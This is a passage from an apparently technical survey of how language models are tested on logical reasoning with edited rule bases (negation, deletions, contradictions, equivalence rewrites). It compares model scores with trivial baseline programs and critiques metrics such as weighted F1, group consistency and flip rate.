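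RoBERTa-Large never scores above 0.37 on "not" edits, even though all four training sets contain "not". This suggests that exposure to the word is not enough, since "not" is where it should have helped most.

### Training that makes "not" matter

*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a similar model can learn negation from better examples, using pairs of ordinary sentences rather than rule bases. The model has to decide whether the first sentence entails the second. "The cowboy fell off a horse" does not entail "The cowboy fell off a racehorse", because it could have been another kind of horse. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the answer, so "The cowboy did not fall off a horse" does entail "The cowboy did not fall off a racehorse".

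A "not" affects the answer only if it applies to the part of the sentence that changes. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", it applies to the fear, so it doesn't affect the answer. Two negations can also cancel each other out, as in "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse". She and colleagues made 1,202 contrast sets of six pairs each, with zero, one or two negations that may or may not affect the answer. A model that ignores negation gets four of the six right.

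They began with DeBERTa, a model of the same type as RoBERTa, trained on three large collections of sentence pairs. They then tried adding other collections, including some made to teach negation. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the six kinds of pair.

| Added training data | No negation | One that affects the answer | Two that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 5.0 | 91.0 |
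| Neg-NLI, existing pairs with negation added by hand | 91.3 | 37.0 | 70.4 |
| MED, crowdsourced pairs, many with negation | 84.8 | 99.5 | 58.9 |
| MoNLI, pairs with at most one negation | 96.2 | 100.0 | 8.9 |
| MoNLI and ScoNe | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Without added data, the model almost always answers as if the "not" were missing. After training on MoNLI, it handles one negation perfectly but nearly always fails when two cancel. MoNLI contains no such cases, so a model can do well on it by reversing the answer whenever it finds a relevant "not". Only the ScoNe training problems rule out that method, and a model trained on them gets all six kinds of pair right. RoBERTa's results are similar.

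Models of this type are therefore probably able to learn negation, which supports the view that ROBUSTLR's training sets lacked the necessary cases. But perfect scores on ScoNe don't show that a model understands "not" in general. The test problems use different nouns from the training problems but the same six constructions, so the model could have learned how to treat each construction separately. She and colleagues describe two programs that would each solve the whole test, one that checks each negation separately and one that counts the negations that matter. They propose examining a model's internal workings to find out whether it uses either. The task also involves only one reasoning step, so it doesn't show whether a model could use what it learned about "not" in a proof with several rules.

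Sanyal and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 scored low because their artificial problems are unlike the text it learned from. Results that She and colleagues got with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions, support that idea. With solved examples and a request to reason step by step, InstructGPT got 82% of the sentence pairs right overall, but only 69% of those with a single negation that affects the answer. They then wrote 74 sets of short unfinished stories in which the sensible ending depends on a "not". InstructGPT's endings were coherent in 92% of cases without examples and 95% with them. Its failure on the sentence pairs was therefore at least partly due to the form of the task.

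### Later models on ROBUSTLR

Newer general-purpose models do much better than GPT-3 appeared to, though the available scores measure something different. He and Roy (2025), in *LogicTree*, tested three models from 2024, without fine-tuning, on 240 randomly chosen ROBUSTLR problems. They checked the reasoning by hand and counted a proof as correct only if every step leading to the answer was valid.

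| | Step-by-step reasoning | Tree-of-thought search | LogicTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.1 | 72.9 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.6 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 80.0 | 85.4 | 97.5 |

In the first column, the model writes out its reasoning in one go. In the second, a program prompts it to explore several lines of reasoning. LogicTree divides the work further by using an ordinary search program that starts from one fact at a time. The program prompts the model to find the rules that might use that fact, then to draw a single conclusion from one rule. It stores each new conclusion and continues until one of them proves or disproves the statement.

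Two features of LogicTree directly handle the edits that the fine-tuned models failed on. When a fact meets only part of a rule's condition, as in "if p and t then q" with the fact p, the program prompts the model to identify the missing facts and check whether they are in the store. If they are not, the program stops pursuing that line of reasoning. The program also returns the answer Unknown, without relying on the model's judgment, if it tries every fact or reaches its limit of 80 steps without settling the statement. The near-perfect scores therefore measure the model and program together. The first column better indicates what the models do alone, and in that column even GPT-4o fails to give a valid proof for about one problem in five.

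These percentages cannot be compared with the 2022 scores to measure progress. An F1 score averaged over families measures something different from a share of valid proofs, and the sample mixes contrast edits with equivalence rewrites, on which the fine-tuned models had already done much better. With only 240 problems, a score near 80% also has a sampling error of about five points either way, so GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 are indistinguishable in the first column. He and Roy's test would need separate scores for each edit and label, rather than a single overall score, to show whether the remaining errors are still concentrated on Unknown.

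## Score answers across a group of edited problems

A suite of edited rule bases produces thousands of answers, which researchers usually summarize with accuracy, weighted F1, group consistency, exact match and flip rate. Each metric omits some information, and on some of them a program that does no reasoning can score about as well as a trained model.

### Accuracy and weighted F1

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of problems. It is easy to interpret, but it depends on how common each label is. In ROBUSTLR's "and" family, when the original answer is True, the seven correct answers are two True, one False and four Unknown. A program that always answers Unknown has an accuracy of 4/7, or 0.57.

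Sanyal and colleagues use weighted F1 to allow for this imbalance. For each label k, let nₖ be the number of problems whose right answer is k, mₖ the number of times the model answers k, and cₖ the number of times that answer is right. With n problems in total,

F1ₖ = 2cₖ / (nₖ + mₖ)

weighted F1 = the sum over all labels of (nₖ / n) × F1ₖ.

The program that always answers Unknown has an F1 of 2 × 4 / (4 + 7), or 0.73, for that label. It scores 0 on the other two labels, so its weighted F1 is 4/7 × 0.73, or 0.42.

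A second program, the conclusion matcher, ignores the facts and the edited rule's condition. It answers True if the rule concludes q and False if it concludes "not q". The simple program described earlier, which applies a rule if any of its conditions matches a fact, gives the same answers on these problems.

| Rule | Facts | Right answer | Conclusion matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| if p then q | p | True | True |
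| if p and t then q | p | Unknown | True |
| if p and t then q | p, t | True | True |
| if p and t then q | p, not t | Unknown | True |
| if p and t then not q | p | Unknown | False |
| if p and t then not q | p, t | False | False |
| if p and t then not q | p, not t | Unknown | False |

It gets three of the seven right, an accuracy of 0.43. Its F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.67 for True, 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.50 for False, and 0 for Unknown. The weighted F1 is 2/7 × 0.67 + 1/7 × 0.50 = 0.26.

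*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that weighted F1 is non-monotonic and questions why anyone would prefer it to accuracy. A model with fewer right answers can get a higher weighted F1. Suppose a model gets three of the four Unknown problems right and wrongly answers True or False on the other four of the seven problems. It has one fewer right answer than the program that always answers Unknown, but its weighted F1 is 0.49, compared with 0.42 for that program.

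Averaging the score over families, as Sanyal and colleagues do, can give a much lower result than calculating it once from all the answers. A model that behaves like the conclusion matcher in half of the "and" families and always answers Unknown in the other half gets half of all the problems right. Its average score over families is 0.34, but a single weighted F1 calculated from all its answers is 0.50. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) objects to averaging F-scores in general, because an F-score, unlike accuracy, is not a share of any actual set of problems.

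### Set the models beside programs that do not reason

The simple program's weighted F1 was close to the scores of two models trained on all three operators. The next table adds accuracy scores and the program that always answers Unknown. Its first four rows come from applying the formulas to the list of edits, and they are the same whether the original answer is True or False.

| | "And" | "Or" | "Not" |
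|---|---|---|---|
| Always Unknown, accuracy | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Always Unknown, weighted F1 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Conclusion matcher, accuracy | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Conclusion matcher, weighted F1 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa-Large, weighted F1 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| T5-Large, weighted F1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Both models score highest on "or", but this doesn't show that they reason better with "or" than with "and", because the conclusion matcher gets almost the same score on "or" without using the rule's condition. On "and", T5-Large scores below a program that always gives the same answer.

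Systems with similar scores can still give different answers, though. In the "not" family, the two programs give different answers to every problem, yet both score 0.33. On "and", both models score closer to the program that always answers Unknown than to the conclusion matcher. But the models get fewer than a third of the Unknown problems in that set right, so neither can be answering Unknown most of the time.

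T5-Large's score on "and" is easier to explain if the model behaves almost like the conclusion matcher. If the matcher got a single Unknown problem right in a family, its weighted F1 there would rise from 0.26 to between 0.51 and 0.53, because F1 for Unknown would no longer be zero. A matcher that did this in two families out of five would average about 0.37, which is T5-Large's score. It would get 10% of the Unknown problems right, close to the reported 13%, but other mixtures of answers could produce the same totals.

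The models' scores also differ from the conclusion matcher's on edits that only add "or", where the matcher would score 1.00 and both models score below 0.85. So both models miss some conclusions that the matcher would get right, and they make up for it by recognising some Unknown problems.

Comparing a low score with that of a trivial program can also change how we interpret it. Sanyal and colleagues trained a model with RoBERTa-Large's design but without the usual pretraining on a large body of text. It scored 0.10 on "and", 0.21 on "or" and 0.10 on "not", and they conclude that pretraining is crucial. A program that always answers True would score 0.08, 0.19 and 0.10 if half of the original answers were True and half False. The model had probably learned to give one answer almost every time, so its low scores are weak evidence of any particular difficulty with "and", "or" or "not".

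### Group consistency and exact match

Gardner and colleagues evaluate models on contrast sets by group consistency, the share of groups in which a model answers every problem correctly. *Back to Square One* (2021) describes a more general version that gives each group the lowest score among its problems.

Guessing at random among three labels would get a whole "and" family right once in 2,187 attempts, and a whole "not" family once in 81. Both programs above have a group consistency of 0 on all three families. But *Back to Square One* warns that a shortcut that works for every member of a group still gets a perfect score.

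Sanyal and colleagues do not report group consistency, but their scores by label set an upper limit on it. A model gets a group right only if it gets every Unknown problem in the group right. So if the scores by label are shares of correct answers, as seems likely, group consistency can be no higher than the model's score on Unknown problems. On the "or" problems, this limit is 0.14 for RoBERTa-Large and 0.07 for T5-Large, although both have a weighted F1 of 0.61.

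Group consistency also depends on accuracy and group size. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) gives the range of possible values. With N groups of b problems each and A right answers in total, the number of fully correct groups is at least A − N(b − 1), or 0 if that is negative, and at most A/b, rounded down. The lower limit applies when every wrong answer is in a different group. At 90% accuracy, group consistency must be between 80% and 90% for pairs, but can be from 30% to 90% for groups of seven. A model may therefore look worse on the "and" family than on the "not" family only because the "and" family has seven members instead of four.

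Johnson and Marasović also show that the kind of edit matters. They tested UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model, on passages that contain a negation. Each passage had three edited versions, which reworded the negation, changed what it applied to or removed it. The smaller of the two models they tested was 66% to 67% accurate on every kind of pair, where a pair is the original passage and one edited version. But it got both members right in 58% of the pairs with a rewording and only 43% of the pairs where the edit changed what the negation applied to. It got the original and all three edits right in 27% of groups. Rewording usually leaves the answer unchanged, so a model that ignores the edit will usually get both members right or both wrong. The 58% therefore doesn't show that the model used the negation.

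To separate consistency from accuracy, they propose a measure called relative consistency. It is the probability that a model with the same number of right answers, scattered at random, would have no more fully correct groups than the model under test. For N pairs with A right answers, the probability of exactly C fully correct pairs is

(N choose C) × (N − C choose A − 2C) × 2^(A − 2C) / (2N choose A).

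The first factor is the number of ways to choose the fully correct pairs. The second is the number of ways to distribute the remaining right answers among the other pairs, with at most one per pair. The third is the number of ways to choose which member is right in each pair with one right answer. Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities for every value from 0 to the observed C. For UnifiedQA-v2, it was 100% on the reworded pairs and 17% on those where the negation applied to something else.

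The calculation assumes that all problems are equally difficult, which is rarely true, and Johnson and Marasović recommend it mainly for pairs. The same reasoning still helps with larger groups. The conclusion matcher gets 71% of the "or" problems right but no complete family. A model with the same accuracy but random mistakes would get about 9% of families completely right, so the matcher's group consistency of 0 points to a systematic error.

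*Conflict-Aware Fusion* uses exact match, which groups answers by rule base instead of by edit. Each rule base has several questions and counts as correct only if the model answers all of them correctly. If each rule base had four questions, a model that always got three of them right would have 75% accuracy and an exact match of 0.

This makes one of the paper's comparisons misleading. On rule bases with a contradiction, the paper reports 0.000 for models without its special training and 56.0% for GPT-4o. The zeros are exact-match scores, but the paper describes the 56.0% as a share of 800 separate questions, so the models that scored zero could have answered a larger share of questions correctly than GPT-4o did. The right answer to all these questions is False, so a program that always answers False would get a perfect score by either measure.

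### Flip rate, invariance and sensitivity

Flip rate is the fraction of problems whose predicted answer changes after an equivalence rewrite. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* and call it Logic Inconsistency.

This formula does not use the correct answer. If a model makes the same mistake on a problem and its rewrite, that does not count as a flip. A program that always answers Unknown has a flip rate of 0, because a constant answer passes any test of invariance.

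Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. Liu and colleagues compared how OpenAI's o3 model answered two sets of rewrites of the same problems. From the first set to the second, 12.5% of the answers went from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only 1.7 percentage points, although at least 23.3% of the answers changed.

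They also trained two versions of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, one on worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The two versions had almost the same accuracy on a mixture of rewrites, 63.5% and 62.7%, but their flip rates were 19.0% and 37.1%, respectively.

A low flip rate is a good sign only if the model also changes its answer when it should. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* tested a training penalty for any difference between a model's predictions on a rule base and on an equivalent rewrite. With this penalty, Qwen2-1.5B's score on combined rewrites rose from 0.635 to 0.993, but its score after the removal of an essential rule fell from 1.000 to 0.590, a drop that testing only the rewrites would have missed.

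Averaging the two kinds of score can also hide the problem. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the same training step raised the average over four tests from 0.36 to 0.60, even though the score on contradictions fell from 0.656 to 0.344. The average rose mostly because the rewrite score went from 0.006 to 1.000.

When there are three labels, a model can change its answer after an edit and still be wrong. A better measure of sensitivity is the share of edits changing the right answer for which the model gets both the original and the edited problem right. Five of the six edits in the "and" family change the right answer. The conclusion matcher changes its answer on three of these, so its sensitivity appears to be 60%, but only one of the three new answers is right. It gets both problems right for one of the five edits, or 20%.

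### What to report

A report on a suite of edited rule bases should include at least the following:

- Give the accuracy for each edit separately, along with its right answer. For ROBUSTLR, this means one figure for each row of the edit list. Keep the original problems separate, because they make up a quarter of the "not" set and models get almost all of them right.
- Give the group consistency and the group size. Calculate it separately for edits that change the right answer and edits that preserve it, and put the two figures side by side.
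- Give the same scores for trivial programs. These should include one program for each constant answer, one that reads only the rule's conclusion, and any other shortcut that would solve the training data.
- If a model samples its answers, so that the same question can get a different answer each time, give the variation between runs.

Liu and colleagues ran models more than once on the original problems to measure how much their answers varied between runs. Qwen3-Next-80B changed 2.6% of its answers between runs, compared with 18% to 19% between different rewrites of the same problems, so chance explains only a small part of the changes between rewrites. Chance affects group consistency more. A model that gets each of the seven problems in a family right 95% of the time, independently, will get all seven right in only about 70% of families on any one run. A classifier that always picks the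 most probable label gives identical answers on repeated runs, so the variation to report is between copies trained from different random starting points.

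## Delete premises and insert contradictions

Deleting a sentence from a rule base tests whether a model's answer depends on the proof. The model should keep its answer if the proof doesn't need the sentence, and should no longer reach the conclusion if it does. Adding a sentence that conflicts with the others is a less clear-cut test, because there are several defensible views of what follows from contradictory premises. Some fine-tuned models have scored zero on contradictions, but a program that always answers True would also score zero.

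### Removing one sentence at a time

In the deletion test described earlier, Clark and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and counted a sentence as critical if every proof of the statement used it. In the example at the start, the critical sentences for "Anna is round" are "Anna is tall", Rule 1 and Rule 2. Deleting "Ben is quiet" or Rule 3 does not change the answer.

The test used 5,904 true statements, each with a rule base of about 19 sentences. Deleting one sentence at a time produced 113,978 edited problems. Usually between one and six sentences in a rule base were critical, meaning that deleting any one of them changed the answer. RoBERTa answered 96.3% of all the edited problems correctly and 81% of those with a critical sentence deleted. A program that always answers True would score 82% and 0%.

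Clark and colleagues also used the results to identify the sentences each answer depended on. When a deletion changed the model's answer, the deleted sentence was almost always critical (an average precision of 98.7%). But on average the model's answer depended on only 86.9% of a statement's critical sentences. In one case, the proof that a squirrel is green needed five sentences. Deleting either of two of them changed the model's answer, but deleting any one of the other three left it True. Deleting a rule unrelated to the proof also changed the answer.

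*PRover* (2020), which describes a model that outputs a proof with its answer, repeats this test and also reports that RoBERTa identified exactly the right set of critical sentences for 74.5% of the statements. RoBERTa's mistakes were concentrated in the other quarter, where it missed about half of the critical sentences on average. If the mistakes had been spread evenly across all the statements, the 74.5% figure would have been only about 50%. RoBERTa's answer therefore depended on the whole proof for most statements and on only part of it for a minority.

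One possible reason is that deleting a fact usually leaves the last rule of the proof in place. The statement is then the conclusion of a rule whose conditions no longer hold. On the electric circuits, the models with deeper training made nearly all their mistakes on statements of this kind.

### What single deletions miss

If a statement has two separate proofs, deleting a single premise may not make it unprovable. Suppose the example also stated "Anna is kind". "Anna is round" would then still be provable after deleting either "Anna is tall" or "Anna is kind", but not after deleting both. A model that keeps answering True after either deletion may be using the remaining proof, or its answer may not depend on the facts at all. Deleting both facts at once would distinguish these cases.

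*PRover* makes two other objections. The method doesn't work if the rule base contains negation, and it finds the sentences that matter without showing how they fit together. A solver can address the first problem by recomputing the label after each deletion, and a sentence can then count as critical if deleting it changes the label in either direction. The second problem is harder to avoid. PRover's model predicts the links between the sentences in a proof, but it did only slightly better on the deletion test, finding the exact critical set for 78.1% of the statements.

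### One template and its variants

Bao and Fu (2026), in *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, combine deletions, contradictions and equivalence rewrites in one benchmark. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* is an expanded version of the same paper. All the problems come from one template, which has a single fact, "Anne is green or blue", and six rules:

1. If someone is green then they are cold.
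2. If someone is blue then they are cold.
3. If someone is cold then they are rough.
4. If someone is rough then they are young.
5. If someone is young then they are cold.
6. If someone is young then they are nice.

The model has to judge four statements: Anne is cold, Anne is rough, Anne is young, and Anne is nice. All four are True. Rule 5 is redundant because Rules 1 and 2 already imply that Anne is cold.

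Each of the 100 groups contains a base problem and its edited versions. One edit deletes a redundant rule, another deletes an essential rule, and a third adds a fact that contradicts the conclusions. Six other edits each rewrite the rules using a different law of logic, and the last edit combines two to five of these laws.

Bao and Fu fine-tuned BERT, a text classifier like RoBERTa, and two small text generators, Qwen2-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B, on 80 of the base problems and none of the edited ones. They tested the models on the other 20 base problems and on the edited versions of all 100, so most of the edited problems were versions of problems the models had trained on. The last column of the next table gives the scores of a program that always answers True.

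| Test | BERT | Qwen2 | TinyLlama | Always True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base problems | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Redundant rule deleted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Essential rule deleted | 0.295 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Contradiction added | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Single rewrites, lowest of six | 0.9925 | 0.9525 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two to five rewrites combined | 1.00 | 0.645 | 0.9925 | 1.00 |

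The program's scores are based on the assumptions that every problem follows the printed example and that Rule 3 is the essential rule. Without Rule 3, "Anne is cold" is still True, but nothing proves the other three statements, so their closed-world label is False. Deleting any other single rule would give the program a different score.

*Less Is More* reports these figures as shares of separate questions, while *Conflict-Aware Fusion* calls them exact-match scores. Only the first description fits, because BERT's 0.295 is exactly 118 of 400 questions but would be an impossible 29.5 of 100 groups as an exact-match score. On this reading, each model answered True to all 400 questions about contradictory rule bases.

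### What the models could have learned

If all the base problems are like the printed one, every answer in the training data is True. A model can then reach perfect accuracy in training by answering True to every question. TinyLlama's results match those of such a model on all but three of the 400 questions, and those three are in the combined rewrites.

The score of 0.25 after essential deletions is far below the 0.50 expected from guessing between two labels, although Bao and Fu describe the scores as near chance. It is what one would expect if a model answered True every time. A model might do so because it has memorised a familiar chain and completes it without checking that each link is there, as Bao and Fu suggest, or because it has never needed another answer. The benchmark can't separate the two explanations.

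Clark and colleagues' result is better evidence about deletion because their training data contained equal numbers of True and False answers. RoBERTa had learned to use both labels, and it still missed almost a fifth of the critical deletions. Adding unprovable statements to the template, such as "Anne is tall", would also show whether a model uses both labels. If a model answered False to these but still answered True after an essential deletion, a habit of always answering True could not explain the error.

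The three models do not behave exactly like the program. BERT gets 18 more questions right after essential deletions, so it must have responded to the missing rule in at least some of them. Qwen2 wrongly answers False to 142 of the 400 questions about combined rewrites, even though it makes few mistakes on the single ones. It may have failed to follow the logic of the longer rules, or reacted to text unlike its training data.

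Another of the paper's examples shows why an edited problem should contain only one change. It merges Rules 1 and 2 into "If someone is green or blue then they are cold" and also deletes Rules 5 and 6. The label for "Anne is nice" becomes False. The original commentary concluded that locally equivalent rules can lead to different conclusions overall. The expanded version corrects this, saying that the label changed only because Rule 6 was deleted.

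### What follows from a contradiction

The benchmark creates a contradiction by adding the fact "Anne is not cold or not nice". The rules prove that she is cold and nice, so the premises cannot all be true. When premises contradict each other, Bao and Fu's convention is to stop reasoning and label every question False.

This is one of several possible conventions. The next table applies four of them to the Anna and Ben example, after adding the fact "Anna is not kind". Rule 1 still proves that she is kind.

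| Convention | Anna is kind | Anna is not kind | Ben is smart | Anna is blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | True and False | True and False | True and False | True and False |
| Stop and answer False | False | False | False | False |
| Stop and abstain | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Keep applying the rules | True and False | True and False | True | Unknown |

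In classical logic, contradictory premises prove every statement, and the argument takes two steps. Suppose the premises are that Anna is kind and that Anna is not kind. Because Anna is kind, she is kind or blue. But she is not kind, so she must be blue. The same argument, with "not blue" in place of "blue", proves that she is not blue.

Systems that avoid this result are called paraconsistent. The last row shows a simple one, which keeps the contradiction from spreading, so "Ben is smart" still follows from the fact and rule about Ben. Another option is to decide which premise to give up, perhaps by trusting facts more than rules. Bao and Fu mention both approaches but leave them for future work.

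Their convention is cautious, since a system that draws no conclusions from faulty premises won't act on a bad conclusion. But it gives the label False an additional meaning. After a deletion, False means that nothing proves the statement, whereas after a contradiction it means that the model should draw no conclusions, even those that have a proof. If a model has only two labels, its output doesn't distinguish these meanings.

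The models could not have learned this policy, because their training data contained no contradictions. Even a perfect classical reasoner that answers True whenever a statement follows from the premises would answer True to all four questions and score 0.00. So would a program that ignored the conflict and kept applying the six rules. The zeros therefore show that the models did not follow the benchmark's convention, but they are almost no evidence of whether the models can recognise a contradiction.

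The same applies to models not trained on the template, such as Gemma-3-4B. It gave the required answer to 43.9% of the contradiction questions, compared with 56.0% for GPT-4o. A model could detect every contradiction and still score 0 if it answered that "Anne is cold" still follows from the rules.

A better test would include a separate label for contradictory premises and an explanation of the convention in the prompt or training data. It could also have the model judge whether the premises are consistent before deciding what follows from them.

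### Checking the labels with Lean

Results from Lean, the classical proof checker used in the expanded paper, matched about 104 of 105 True labels (99.0%) but only about 30 of 82 False labels (36.6%).

Most of this gap comes from the closed-world reading. With Rule 3 deleted, the benchmark labels "Anne is rough" False because nothing proves it, but a False label in Lean would require a proof that she is not rough, and there isn't one.

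Bao and Fu acknowledge the mismatch and propose either giving Lean extra axioms for the closed-world assumption or using Lean only for True answers and a forward chainer for False ones. The second remedy would remove the disagreement, but it wouldn't independently check the False labels if a forward chainer had originally assigned them.

Lean cannot determine the correct labels for contradictory premises either. A small trial used the premises that all men are mortal, that Socrates is a man and that Socrates is not mortal. Lean accepted three proofs that stopped after showing the contradiction and rejected five other attempts, which had continued reasoning without a valid proof or contained code errors. All eight results matched the expected ones, but they do not show that answering False follows from Lean's results. The printed proof establishes that Socrates is mortal before reaching the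 contradiction. Lean would accept a proof of any statement from that contradiction, and the rule that a model should stop there comes from the benchmark.

### A test with a third label

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, avoid one of these problems by allowing the answer "Indeterminate". They tested 16 openly available models without fine-tuning them. Each test question has one starting fact and a chain of rules like "If A then B", with meaningless names in place of people and attributes.

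The test has three parts. One lengthens the chain from a single rule to 128, and another adds up to 128 irrelevant rules to a chain of four. The third uses a chain of five rules and adds a sentence denying the second rule's conclusion. The final conclusion does not appear in this sentence, so a model can't find the conflict just by comparing the sentence with the question. The required answer is Indeterminate.

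All seven models designed to give short, direct answers solved every problem with 128 rules. On contradictions, six of them scored 0 and the seventh gave the required answer once in 320 attempts. The nine models trained to reason at length before answering scored between 0.075 and 0.725.

Islam and colleagues point out that their label is also a convention. The prompt offers three answers but doesn't explain that Indeterminate covers conflicting premises, so a low score may reflect how a model interpreted the instructions. The problem is smaller than in Bao and Fu's benchmark because Indeterminate is a natural answer for a model that detects something wrong.

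The right answer to every problem in the first two parts is True, so a program that always answers True would score 1.00 on both and 0.00 on the third. The seven direct-answer models came close to this pattern, although a few made mistakes when there were many irrelevant rules. Their perfect scores on long chains are therefore weak evidence that they followed 128 steps. They also had a limit of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which left no room to write the steps out.

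The position of the contradiction is more revealing. Premise order does not matter under any of the conventions described above, so a consistent reasoner should do equally well whether the conflicting sentence comes before or after the rules. Each figure in the next table is the share of 20 problems for which the model gave the required answer.

| Model | Contradiction first | Contradiction last |
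|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-12B-QAT | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Four of these models did much better when the contradiction came last. Two models not in the table, DeepSeek-R1-14B and a version of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, did better when it came first. Each figure is based on only 20 problems, and each position used different problems, so some of these differences could be due to chance. But if the larger differences are real, the choice of label cannot explain them, because the required answer is the same in both columns.

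Two more kinds of problem would make the results easier to interpret. Deleting one rule from a chain of 128 would change the right answer from True to Indeterminate, so a model that always answers True would fail. Adding a harmless denial, such as a denial of an irrelevant rule's conclusion, would leave the right answer as True. Without that control, a program could get a perfect score on all three parts by answering Indeterminate whenever a premise contains the words "is false" and True otherwise.

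## Rewrite rules and wording without changing the answer

Rewriting a rule, renaming the people in it or moving it to another line can leave what follows from the rule base unchanged. Trained reasoners usually still answer correctly when two rules are combined into one, but they fail on most contrapositives. Unfamiliar names or phrasing can also lower their scores by many points. ROBUSTLR's scores overstate performance on contrapositives because each score counts the original problem as well as its rewrite.

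### The laws and their English forms

In classical logic, "if p then q" rules out only the situation where p is true and q is false. "If not q then not p" and "not p or q" also rule out only that situation, so all three have the same meaning. The next table gives these laws and the others that the main test suites use. As before, p stands for "Anna is tall", q for "Anna is kind" and t for "Anna is quiet", and r now stands for "Anna is round".

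| Law | Original | Rewrite | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrapositive | If Anna is tall then she is kind. | If Anna is not kind then she is not tall. | p → q ≡ ¬q → ¬p |
| Merged conclusions | If Anna is tall then she is kind. If Anna is tall then she is round. | If Anna is tall then she is kind and round. | (p → q) ∧ (p → r) ≡ p → (q ∧ r) |
| Merged conditions | If Anna is tall then she is kind. If Anna is quiet then she is kind. | If Anna is tall or quiet then she is kind. | (p → q) ∧ (t → q) ≡ (p ∨ t) → q |
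| De Morgan, for "and" | If Anna is not both tall and quiet then she is kind. | If Anna is not tall or not quiet then she is kind. | ¬(p ∧ t) ≡ ¬p ∨ ¬t |
| De Morgan, for "or" | If Anna is neither tall nor quiet then she is kind. | If Anna is not tall and not quiet then she is kind. | ¬(p ∨ t) ≡ ¬p ∧ ¬t |
| Double negation | If Anna is tall then she is kind. | If it is not the case that Anna is not tall then she is kind. | p ≡ ¬¬p |
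| Material implication | If Anna is tall then she is kind. | Anna is not tall, or she is kind. | p → q ≡ ¬p ∨ q |

ROBUSTLR tests the contrapositive and the two merges, which Sanyal and colleagues call distributive laws. Liu and colleagues test De Morgan's laws, double negation and material implication.

After either merge, a forward chainer can apply the new rule to the same facts and reach the same conclusions, as long as it handles "and" and "or" correctly. With double negation or De Morgan's laws, it may have to simplify the condition before matching it to a fact. Material implication leaves no condition to match. To get from "Anna is not tall, or she is kind" and "Anna is tall" to "Anna is kind", a reasoner has to rule out "Anna is not tall", which a plain forward chainer can't do. It can't handle the contrapositive either, as explained earlier, so these last two rewrites preserve the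 answer only where labels follow classical logic, as they do in both suites.

### ROBUSTLR's equivalence sets

Sanyal and colleagues made a set of 20,000 instances for each of their three laws. For the contrapositive set they replaced every rule with its contrapositive, and for the other two they merged pairs of rules. The next table gives the weighted F1 scores. The training data for the fine-tuned models and the model without pretraining was the All set, which contains "and", "or" and "not".

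| | Contrapositive | Merged conclusions | Merged conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| T5-Large | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| T5-3B | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| T5-11B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa design, no pretraining | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| People | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

On average, these scores are much higher than the same models' scores on the contrast sets. But the model without pretraining does only about as well as a program that always gives the same answer. The contrapositive set has three labels in roughly equal numbers, and the merged sets contain no Unknown problems.

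The contrapositive is the hardest law for every model, though T5-11B does equally badly on merged conclusions. Sanyal and colleagues note that a contrapositive adds two negations, which the models already handle badly. The choice of training set made little difference, and RoBERTa-Large scored between 0.78 and 0.80 with all four training sets. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that a model must understand how the operators interact with "if", as well as the operators themselves. A simpler explanation is that nothing in the training data required a model to reason backwards from a false conclusion.

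The paper attributes the lower scores on merged conclusions to the strictness of "and", since a statement with "and" holds only if both parts hold. That would make sense if "and" were in the condition, where it makes a rule harder to apply. In "If Anna is tall then she is kind and round", "and" is in the conclusion, so the rule is no harder to apply.

Unfamiliarity is a more likely cause. The sampling procedure described earlier gives each rule only one conclusion, so after training on All, a model has seen many rules like "If Anna is tall or quiet then she is kind", but probably none that end with "kind and round". The results on merged conditions partly support this explanation. The NOT training set has no rules with two conditions, and RoBERTa-Large scores only 0.74 on merged conditions after training on it, compared with 0.95 after OR+NOT. But T5-Large scores 0.97 on the same test after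 NOT training, so unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation.

### How much of the score comes from the original problem

Each score covers the original problem and its rewrite, which have the same right answer. Suppose that answer is True, and a model solves the original but not the rewrite. Two problems have the right answer True, the model answers True once, and it is right that time. By the formula given earlier,

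F1 = 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67.

True is the only right answer in the pair, so the weighted F1 is also 0.67. A model that solves every original and none of the rewrites therefore scores 0.67. If it solves a share a of the rewrites, then

score = 2/3 + a/3, so a = 3 × score − 2.

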